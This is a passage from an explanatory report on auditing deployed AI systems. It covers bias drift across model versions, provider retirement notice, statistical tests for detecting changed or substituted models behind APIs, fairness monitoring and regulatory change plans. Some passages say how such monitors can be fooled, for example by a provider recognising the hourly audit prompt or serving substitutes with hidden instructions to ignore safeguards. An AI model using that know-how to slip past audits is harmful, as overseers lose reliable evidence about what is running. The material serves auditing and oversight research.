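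A joint test of all nine effects did reject the hypothesis that none had changed (p = 0.005). Several moderate shifts can together be good evidence of change even if none is convincing alone. However, the joint p-value may be somewhat too low, because formulas of this kind tend to overstate the evidence when a test of nine effects rests on only 36 names. GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences probably changed, but nobody can say with confidence which preference did.

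Auditors also cannot determine the cause from the outputs. OpenAI may have served the same weights differently or put a different model under the same name. The records from 2025 do not include the model name the API returned, so even the claim that GPT-4.1 gave those answers depends on the program Facchini used to collect them.

Ordinary variation between runs is another possible explanation, and a single repetition after five weeks is weak evidence against it. The elite premiums of two other models changed more between September and October 2026 than GPT-4.1's did in a year. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed the correction at the level of names. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, a change that did not pass, and had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of its September run. An auditor who tested that model only once could have reported quite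 different premiums depending on the hour.

### What happened to the replaced models

Google, Mistral and the company that hosted DeepSeek's model had all withdrawn the 2025 models by June 2026. A deployer would probably have moved to the successor, so Facchini compared each model with the one that took its place:

| Provider | Elite premium, old model | Elite premium, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | d = 0.37 (€12,966) | d = 0.34 (€24,987) |
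| Google | d = 0.42 (€32,141) | d = 0.41 (€21,051) |
| DeepSeek | d = 0.24 (€31,421) | d = 0.77 (€75,055) |
| Mistral | d = 0.23 (€24,084) | d = 0.51 (€19,691) |

In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed significantly between the old model and its successor. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the comparisons. Only the OpenAI models were measured on the same day. The other three pairs were measured a year apart, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of a new model from whatever else changed.

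Mistral's row shows why an auditor should report more than one measure. Its d more than doubled although the gap in euros shrank, because the new model's amounts varied much less. The old DeepSeek model funded elite graduates slightly more often than others (a gap of 7 percentage points) and gave them about €30,000 more than other funded founders. In the new model, the gap in funding decisions is 33 points, but the difference among funded founders is about €9,000. A regulator who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded an improvement.

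The direction of the bias varied far less than its size. Elite graduates got more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, which covered ten models. In October's 36 combinations of model and pitch, the premium was significant in 33, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. All these runs used the same names and six universities, so they show that the preference holds across models and pitches, but they are much weaker evidence about other universities or kinds of decision.

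### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models. The table compares the minimum notice for retiring a generally available model with one recent case. Anthropic's case comes from its *Model deprecations*.

| Company | Stated minimum | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
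| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks (3 days for a redirection) | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is documented |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral thus gave half the notice set out in their own policies. OpenAI reserves the right to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but according to Facchini it gave no reason in this case. Notice can also differ between products. When OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from the ChatGPT app in February 2026, users had about two weeks' warning, and the API did not change at the time (OpenAI, 2026).

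No contract that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period for model changes. Providers make these promises in documentation, which they can rewrite. In late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. The current page promises 60 days' notice. It still lists earliest retirement dates about a year after release for new models, but under the heading "tentative".

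All these periods concern retirement. Nobody promises to announce version drift, and documents rarely record when it happens. For example, OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year but does not list the changes, so Facchini could not check whether one of them had affected GPT-4.1.

### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these findings with a theory of "evidence anchoring", which depends on where the audited property lies and who controls the model. A property may belong to one model, like a bug in a particular version, or to a whole class of models, like a bias they all learned from similar data. Either the organisation that is accountable for the system or a third party may control changes to the model. If a deployer runs its own copy of an open model, it decides when the model changes, so a conventional audit works.

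A bias is difficult to audit when it is shared by a class of models and a provider controls the model in use. Facchini argues that when the model changes, the bias remains but the evidence about it goes out of date, and that neither the deployer nor the regulator can tell this from the audit report or the model's answers. The deployer ends up justifying a system it does not control with evidence about a model that may no longer be running.

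The theory fits the venture-screening results well, but Facchini formulated it after seeing the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are not an independent test. Only the prediction that the premium would hold across pitches came before the data. The suggested cause, similar training data, is plausible but untested. The theory is also hard to apply in advance, because an auditor must test several models to learn that a bias belongs to a class. In 2025, for example, an auditor could have taken GPT-4.1's premium for French names to be a lasting property.

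### Whether audits can keep up

One of Facchini's proposals is to audit a class of models instead of a single one. This is practical for tests that software can run and score, as in the October round, which made 194,400 calls in two days. A regulator would learn which biases to expect in the next model but couldn't certify that model, because rules usually limit the size of a gap. A regulator who knows that DeepSeek's models favour elite graduates still doesn't know whether d is 0.24 or 0.77. Rare failures and faults specific to one version would still need their own tests.

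Facchini also wants every response to carry a record of the model version that produced it. Providers know what they are running, so this should be easy. Since 2023, OpenAI's API has offered something similar, a "system fingerprint" that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The code is difficult to use, however. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports up to half a dozen different codes when a developer made the same call a hundred times. Several server configurations may have been running at once. An auditor would therefore have to compare sets of codes, and could not tell from a new code whether the change matters.

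An auditor who records only the model's name would miss version drift. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October, even though its elite premium rose. The provider also supplies that name, so the auditor has to trust it unless a cryptographic or hardware proof supports it.

The third proposal is to repeat an audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals, such as the one year that an employer can rely on a bias audit under New York's Local Law 144. This is feasible when a provider announces a model's retirement in advance. OpenAI's API includes a shutdown date for models due to retire, which a deployer's software can check every day, and even 60 days is enough to rerun an automated test. A redirection like Google's leaves no time for this if it is announced on the day of the switch. For unannounced changes, a deployer needs statistical tests that detect them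 from the model's answers.

Frequent releases could make the duty expensive. Google released four Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, and a deployer who adopted each one would have needed four audits in under four months. Each audit requires an independent auditor to review the system and sign a report, which costs more than running the queries. A workable rule might require a short automated test after every change and a full audit only if the results move by more than a set amount. Even the short test needs about 3,140 people per group in each round to detect a 5-point change in an approval gap. That is twice as many as a single audit needs to detect a 5-point gap, because both measurements contain sampling error.

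A repeated audit must also use the same prompts and settings. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompt only because the 2025 prompts were still on file and were byte-for-byte identical. An auditor may be unable to reuse other settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Anthropic's newest API version rejects requests that set the temperature, and Google marked the same setting for removal in July 2026.

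Deployers who need a model to stay the same for years can run an open one on their own computers, but they then have to maintain the system themselves and do without the strongest commercial models. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, although it does not promise in its documentation to keep serving the model in the same way.

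## Statistical tests that detect a changed model

Providers rarely announce version drift, so an auditor has to look for it in the model's answers. This is what statisticians call a two-sample problem, in which the auditor must decide whether the same model produced yesterday's answers and today's, when both sets are partly random.

Suppose a model answered "yes" to a question 70 times out of 100 yesterday and 55 times out of 100 today. In a permutation test, the auditor randomly divides the 200 answers into two piles of 100, notes the difference in the number of "yes" answers, and repeats this thousands of times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "yesterday" and "today" are arbitrary, and the real difference should look like one of the shuffled ones. Here about 4% of shuffles give a difference of 15 or more, so the p-value is about 0.04. An auditor who works at the 5% level would report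 a change.

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model and compare its outputs with those from a provider's API, instead of comparing the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. The same test can then expose a provider that secretly serves a cheaper substitute, such as a quantized version, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

### Comparing whole replies

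Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but two sets of paragraphs may have no reply in common even if one model wrote them all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore measure how similar replies are. Their measure lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates:

distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

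If the same model wrote both samples, replies from different samples are about as similar as replies from the same sample, so the distance between the samples is close to zero. A permutation test shows whether the measured distance is larger than chance would explain.

The researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each, with replies of up to 50 tokens. At the 5% level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as a provider's output). In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (particular models offered by particular providers) whose providers all claimed to be serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed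 every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar and needed only black-box access to the provider and a trusted sample for comparison.

Comparing replies position by position makes the test sensitive to trivial formatting differences. One provider's API left out the space at the start of every reply, which shifted all the characters, and the test flagged it in 100% of trials. The figure fell to 21% when Zhu, Ye and colleagues restored the space (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). A dishonest provider could also recognise repeated prompts and answer them with the genuine model.

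Their own test sends the API 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once. The auditor also generates 100 replies to each prompt with the genuine model on a local computer. Each reply gets a score for how unlikely its tokens are under the genuine model, which is the average logarithm of each token's place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. If the API serves the genuine model, its reply's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores of the 100 local replies. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly, and an uneven spread suggests a substitute.

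Zhu and colleagues assumed that a provider might send only some requests to the substitute model, so they averaged the test's power, or its chance of detecting the substitution, over every possible share of requests. The average power was 86% to 90% for models with hidden instructions to ignore their safeguards, and 39% to 64% for models quantized to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models quantized to 8 bits, it was about 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

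The rank-based test needs open weights and a computer that can run them, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT or Claude. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter comparison, in which the provider and the auditor generate text from the same random seed. This removes most of the randomness and makes cheating much harder to hide, but the provider has to cooperate.

### Fingerprint prompts and resellers

A fingerprint is a signature that distinguishes one model from others. *AdaptPrint* (2026) contrasts fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, with watermarks, which are added on purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a black-box method called LLMmap, which sends prompts to a model and estimates how likely each of several known models would be to produce the replies. Its designers chose prompts whose results survive small changes to a model, which helps an auditor identify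 an unknown model but makes the method unsuitable for detecting slight drift. Zhu and colleagues report that fingerprinting misses quantized substitutes.

Identifying the model matters most with resellers, which sell access to many providers' models through a single API. A reseller can increase its profit by charging for an expensive model and forwarding requests to a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. The test works because language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, each model picks some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models.

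The auditor first asks the official API five such questions, 1,000 times each, and stores how often it chose each option. The auditor then asks the reseller the same questions 50 times each. For every option, a chi-squared test compares the observed count with the count expected if both endpoints had the same preferences:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

This gives a p-value for each question. Some questions distinguish two models much better than others, so the test combines the p-values in a way that lets one strong result count:

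T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to T, while a p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318. If four questions give 0.5 and one gives 0.001, T is about 64, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. The evidence against substitutes was clearly stronger than against honest endpoints, even when both models came from the same family, such as Claude. For the four claimed models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these models cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and the stored reference answers cost 6 to 96 cents. In simulations, the researchers could also use the stored answers to identify which of the 15 other models the reseller was using and roughly what share of requests it diverted.

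However, a failed test does not prove fraud. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's Flash model but added an instruction such as "answer in lower case", the test rejected it in at least 99 of 100 audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes to its settings. The auditor also has to trust the official API. If the provider updates its model after the auditor stores the reference answers, an honest reseller may fail the test.

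### Log-probability tracking

All these tests work with sampled text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a much cheaper test on the log probabilities that some APIs return:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. APIs that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
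2. Repeat the request until there are, for example, ten responses from each period.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a response's list, use the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to see whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

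Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 last week and have −0.56, −1.52 and −2.34 today. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, so the test statistic is 0.06. Whether that indicates a change in the model depends on how much the values normally vary.

The numbers a model returns vary even between identical calls to an unchanged model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the calculation runs. Successive requests may also go to different processors. An auditor who checked whether the numbers were identical would therefore detect a change almost every time, even if the model had stayed the same.

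A single arbitrary letter is enough as a prompt because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, and therefore its response to almost any prompt. Gao and colleagues had already seen this when they fine-tuned a model on computer code and their test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text.

Chauvin and colleagues created the TinyChange benchmark to measure how small a change the test can detect. It produces 58 altered versions of an open model, graded from barely changed to badly damaged. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights, or a fraction of their weights removed. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The table gives each method's AUC for telling altered models from unaltered ones.

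| Method | AUC (95% interval) | One set of answers an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

At GPT-4.1's prices, log-probability tracking costs about a thousandth as much as model equality testing, and it detects a change as small as a single fine-tuning step. It also detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions detected removals only when they reached one in 16, and model equality testing only when they reached one in two. On average, though, it outperforms the algebra questions by less than the margin of error, so its main advantage over them is price. No method was good at detecting small amounts of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set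 of added parameters. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

### When a provider hides the log probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for the rest that needs only the output text.

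At temperature zero, a model is supposed to pick the likeliest token every time. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, small variations in the calculation can change which one it picks. The researchers call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and asks for three more at every later check.

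The test averages over five border inputs because a single one could give a false alarm. When two tokens are tied, three answers from an unchanged model all agree 25% of the time (2 × ½³), which makes the tie appear to have broken. All five inputs would do this together only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

On a larger version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.88 for the best rival that used only text. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $2.20 a year with the method and $67 with the rival. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. However, the method requires control of the temperature, which Anthropic's newest API version does not allow. It also fails if the provider hides the start of the model's output, as some providers do with reasoning.

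### False alarms

A test cheap enough to run every hour can produce many false alarms. There are about 720 hours in a month, so at the 1% significance level, hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about seven false alarms a month (720 × 0.01 = 7.2). Across 189 endpoints, the number Chauvin and colleagues monitored using log probabilities, the expected total would be about 1,360. If consecutive tests share data, the alarms tend to cluster, but their average number stays the same.

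In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect on AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. A judge regularly regraded answers that people had already graded, and after every new grade an ordinary test at the 5% level checked whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

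The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm in a month to 1%, each hourly test must use a significance level of 0.01/720, or about 0.0014%. A small permutation test can barely reach this level. Twenty responses can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so an auditor with ten responses from each period could report a change only if no other split gave as large a difference as the real one. The correction also requires a fixed number of tests, but monitoring may have no planned end.

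In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues instead set a very high threshold. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, this flagged 37 suspected changes. The rule's error rate is unknown because nobody outside the providers knew when the models had changed. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes, but neither would give details. The high threshold must also miss many small changes, so the monitor does not share the laboratory test's sensitivity to a single fine-tuning step.

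The border-input study counted a change only if an endpoint's answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Eight of 53 endpoints met this condition in 23 days, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, the replacement of a Mistral model with a newer one. The rule delays detection by several days. According to Xie (2026) in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the basic trade-off in all such monitoring is that a stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

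Some newer tests remain valid however often the auditor looks. They work like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each score:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (expected score − observed score))

The auditor chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the score. In this version the auditor bets that scores have fallen, and can use a second version to bet that they have risen. If the average score has not changed, the bets are fair, so the stake does not grow on average. The probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however many tests the auditor runs, so the auditor can raise the alarm at 100.

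Li set a limit of 10% of runs for false alarms. The test raised them in 3% and detected 97% of real changes to the judge on the first dataset. An older method, which Li calibrated on unchanged data, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the subtlest change in only 8% of runs. Li knew the expected score exactly because the judge had graded the whole fixed set at the start. An auditor who has to estimate that score from a sample gets a weaker guarantee.

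If an auditor uses a judge to grade free text and the grades fall, either the audited model or the judge may have changed. Li's fixed set of human-graded answers helps to separate the two, since a change in the audited model cannot affect the grades the judge gives to old answers.

### What an alarm means for an audit

None of these tests measures the property the audit examined. They detect new processors and software as well as new weights, and some of the changes they find are trivial. In one case flagged by log-probability tracking, the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the distance between the endpoints' replies explained only about 39%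 of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Changes can also go undetected. A provider could shorten answers without affecting the first token, and a new filter that blocks only dangerous requests would probably not change the response to "x". A provider that recognised the hourly "x" could keep answering it with the old model.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap first check to prompt further investigation. An alarm can warn a deployer that the old audit may no longer apply, but the auditor still has to measure an approval gap again to find out whether it has changed.

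## Systems that keep adapting after deployment

An audit result can go out of date even if the provider makes no changes to the system. The conditions in which a fixed model is used may change. A system may retrain itself on new data, including data that its own decisions produced. It may also adapt to its user by storing earlier conversations or instructions.

### A fixed model in a changing world

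Distribution shift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives (covariate shift) or in how those inputs relate to the right answer (concept drift). For a model that predicts admissions from an emergency department, a rise in the number of older patients is covariate shift. If the hospital starts sending home patients it used to admit, that is concept drift, because the same symptoms now lead to a different outcome.

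*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts hospital admissions. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the six years, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have seen no problem. But the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, and the model's performance declined mostly between 2020 and 2022.

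The two results are compatible because AUC measures only whether the model ranks patients correctly. If 200 patients arrive in a day and the model overstates each one's chance of admission by 3.7 percentage points, the ranking stays the same but the forecast is 7.4 beds too high. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better (0.892).

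A shift can also disrupt a hospital's work directly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes that a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care.

### Retraining on the system's own results

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 fraud checks a month in two districts, each with 10,000 claimants. The true fraud rate is 10% in district A and 12% in district B. The system starts with an equal split. Each month, it retrains on the latest results and divides the next month's checks in proportion to the fraud found. On average, this happens:

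| Month | Checks in A | Checks in B | Fraud found in A | Fraud found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 455 | 545 | 45 | 65 |
| 3 | 410 | 590 | 41 | 71 |
| 4 | 367 | 633 | 37 | 76 |
| 5 | 325 | 675 | 33 | 81 |
| 6 | 287 | 713 | 29 | 86 |

In the first month, claimants in both districts have a 5% chance of a check, and the system passes an audit for equal treatment. By month 6, the chance is 2.9% in district A and 7.1% in district B. The office now records three times as much fraud in district B as in district A, although the true rate is a fifth higher. The retraining rule has not changed, so an auditor comparing the code with the audited version would find no difference. The office could stop the loop by using the fraud found per check, which stays at 10% in district A and 12% in district B however it divides the checks.

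Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a similar loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random with odds proportional to the crimes recorded in each area so far. Only crimes that the officer discovers are recorded. If visits uncover crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets almost all the patrols.

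The feedback loop can take a very long time to develop. If the record starts with 100 crimes in each area, the second area's average lead reaches two to one only after about 300,000 recorded crimes, because the old records dilute the new ones. Loops develop faster in systems that favour recent data or always choose the top-ranked area. PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles police used at the time, did both. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, Lum and Isaac found that PredPol kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

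Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the record no matter where police patrol. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the first area should get 48% of patrols, but it gets 46% if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and 38% if reported crimes have a weight of a tenth. All these results come from models and simulations, so they show how a loop can arise but not how often one has distorted real policing.

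Recommender systems have the same problem, because people can click only on what the system shows them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, cited by Vadlamani and colleagues, found that this feedback can make users' choices more alike without making the recommendations more useful.

### Memory and accumulated instructions

A language model's input may change even when its weights stay fixed. A chatbot with a memory adds notes from earlier conversations to its input, but an auditor who opens a new account tests it without any such notes. The study of user awareness described earlier found that a user's identity alone can shift a model's answers, and a memory can store much more than the user's identity.

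An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, often reads a file of standing instructions before it starts work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied one such set-up for six weeks, in which three AI tools edited a personal collection of documents every day under shared rules. The policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur. The log recorded 118 failures, of which 23 led to a new or edited rule and 38 to new code or settings.

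Outdated documentation made up the largest group, with 48 failures. This is a problem because agents treat such documents as true. In the monthly audit, another model looked for outdated statements and found only about half of the known ones.

Some rules were no longer needed. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not return even without its fix. These results are exploratory, since they come from one user and three runs per condition, but they suggest that an auditor of an agent should save its instructions, memory and tools along with the model's name. The audited collection of documents changed 912 times in six weeks.

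### Late and missing outcomes

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most direct way to detect deterioration, but the outcomes may arrive too late. Suppose a lender makes 350 loans a month to one group and counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year. To detect a rise in the default rate from 10% to 15% with 80% power, an auditor needs about 680 loans from before the change and 680 from after it. The lender makes the later loans in two months, but their outcomes aren't all known until 14 months after the change.

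Other outcomes are never observed, because lenders see repayments only from people they accepted, employers see the work only of people they hired, and courts learn about reoffending only among people they released. Suppose a lender's model used to accept 300 people from a group, of whom 270 repaid. After a shift it accepts 200, of whom 190 repay. The model now refuses 100 people, 80 of whom would have repaid, yet its performance appears to have improved because the repayment rate has risen from 90% to 95%.

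The lender could learn about the people it would otherwise refuse by accepting a few of them at random, at the cost of some bad loans. Without that, the auditor has to monitor something available immediately, such as approval rates or the inputs. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that such indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter to patients.

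### Measuring a shift in the data

The population stability index compares two distributions after sorting the data into bins, such as income bands:

index = sum over bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a bin's share of the data at the time of the audit and p is its share now. If the shares of two bins move from 50/50 to 70/30, the index is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a negligible shift and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

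The rule does not account for sample size. With ten bins, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 when each sample has 100 people, and about 0.018 when each has 1,000.

A monitor that always uses the previous month as its baseline can miss a slow drift. In the benefits example, the index for the split of checks never exceeds 0.01 from one month to the next, but it reaches 0.19 between month 1 and month 6.

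The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples without grouping values into bins. For every value x, the auditor calculates the share of each sample at or below x. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 40% of last year's patients were 50 or younger, 55% of this month's are, and the shares differ less at every other age, the statistic is 0.15. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 0.19 for two samples of 100 and 0.09 for two samples of 500, so this difference would be significant only with the larger samples.

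*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to medical models that retrain repeatedly. Its drift score for a sepsis model is the share of 34 patient measurements whose distribution has changed significantly. The score distinguished batches of patients from the original hospital from batches from another hospital with an AUC of 0.82 for batches of 25, and perfectly for batches of 100 or more. At the lower alarm threshold, the test flagged every batch of 500 from the other hospital and raised no false alarms.

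The index and the test can miss concept drift when they monitor only inputs, and they can also miss damage from retraining. In one trial, Afdideh and colleagues mixed another hospital's records into the training data while the incoming patients stayed the same. The drift score was zero, but the retrained model detected 70.2% of sepsis cases, compared with 72.3% for the original. A direct comparison with the original model flagged the decline because it exceeded the researchers' tolerance of 1.5 points.

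### Fairness audits that can run indefinitely

An auditor who tests for unequal treatment every month has the false-alarm problem described for hourly drift tests. The betting method used there also works here. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, let an auditor bet on the difference between two groups. Each round uses one new decision from each group, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal:

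new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

A positive λ is a bet that the model favours group A, and a negative λ is a bet that it favours group B. The auditor reports unequal treatment only if the stake reaches 20 (1/0.05), which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%.

With λ = 0.3, the stake grows by 30% when the model approves only the person from group A, shrinks by 30% when it approves only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the average stake stays at 1. If many auditors played this fair game, each starting with 1 and stopping at 20, at most 5% could reach 20, because a larger share would raise the average stake above 1. The 5% limit therefore holds however often the auditor checks the results.

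The bank in the earlier example approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other. With λ = 0.3, the stake would reach 20 after about 135 pairs of decisions. A real auditor needs more pairs because they don't know the best bet in advance. The algorithm therefore starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it according to which bets would have paid off so far. The expected number of pairs grows roughly with 1/gap², as in an ordinary audit.

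Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. With correction, the ordinary test was usually slower.

The guarantee against false alarms also holds when the model or population changes during the audit, as long as the two groups' average decisions remain equal at every step. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that soon closes. The auditor can also use data collected for another purpose by giving more weight to people the collection was less likely to include. Weighting cannot recover the outcomes of refused applicants, because no weight can make up for a zero chance of inclusion.

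An auditor checking many groups can run one bet for each. The standard correction for 40 groups raises the threshold for any single stake from 20 to 800. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study ways to combine the stakes instead. Multiplying them works well when the model treats many groups slightly wrongly: 40 stakes of only 1.08 have a product of about 22, enough for an alarm. Averaging works better when only one group is affected, because in a product, losses on the other 39 bets can cancel that group's gain. Their balanced test is fast in both situations. An alarm from the combined stake means only that at least one group has a problem, so the auditor still has to find out which.

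### When an updated system counts as a new one

A model that retrains weekly would need a full audit every week if every update counted as creating a new system. But if updates never triggered a new audit, the system in use might no longer resemble the one that was audited. Regulators have tried to use pre-approved change plans to settle in advance which updates require a new audit.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, accepts such plans from manufacturers of AI devices. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

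One of the FDA's examples is a system that highlights possible tumours. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the system faster if its accuracy stays above a set level, so a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application. The manufacturer would need a new application for a version used with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too.

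The plans are optional. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024 had one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under one of these plans. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans, and its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the original, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original device's targets of detecting more than 30% of cases and clearing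 more than 80% of other patients. The researchers also had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the original.

This margin is generous for a device that detected 41% of cases, since a loss of nine percentage points would mean missing more than a fifth of the patients it used to find. Comparing each update with the original version prevents several small losses from adding up. But the 300 cases date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how either version performs on today's patients.

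Change plans also cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. The AI Act already has an exemption for planned changes, and a European proposal would introduce change plans for medical devices. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal but argue that it does not suit systems that learn continuously, or agents that consult databases whose contents change. Many manufacturers currently avoid the problem by freezing their models, which then become less accurate as patients and medical practice change.

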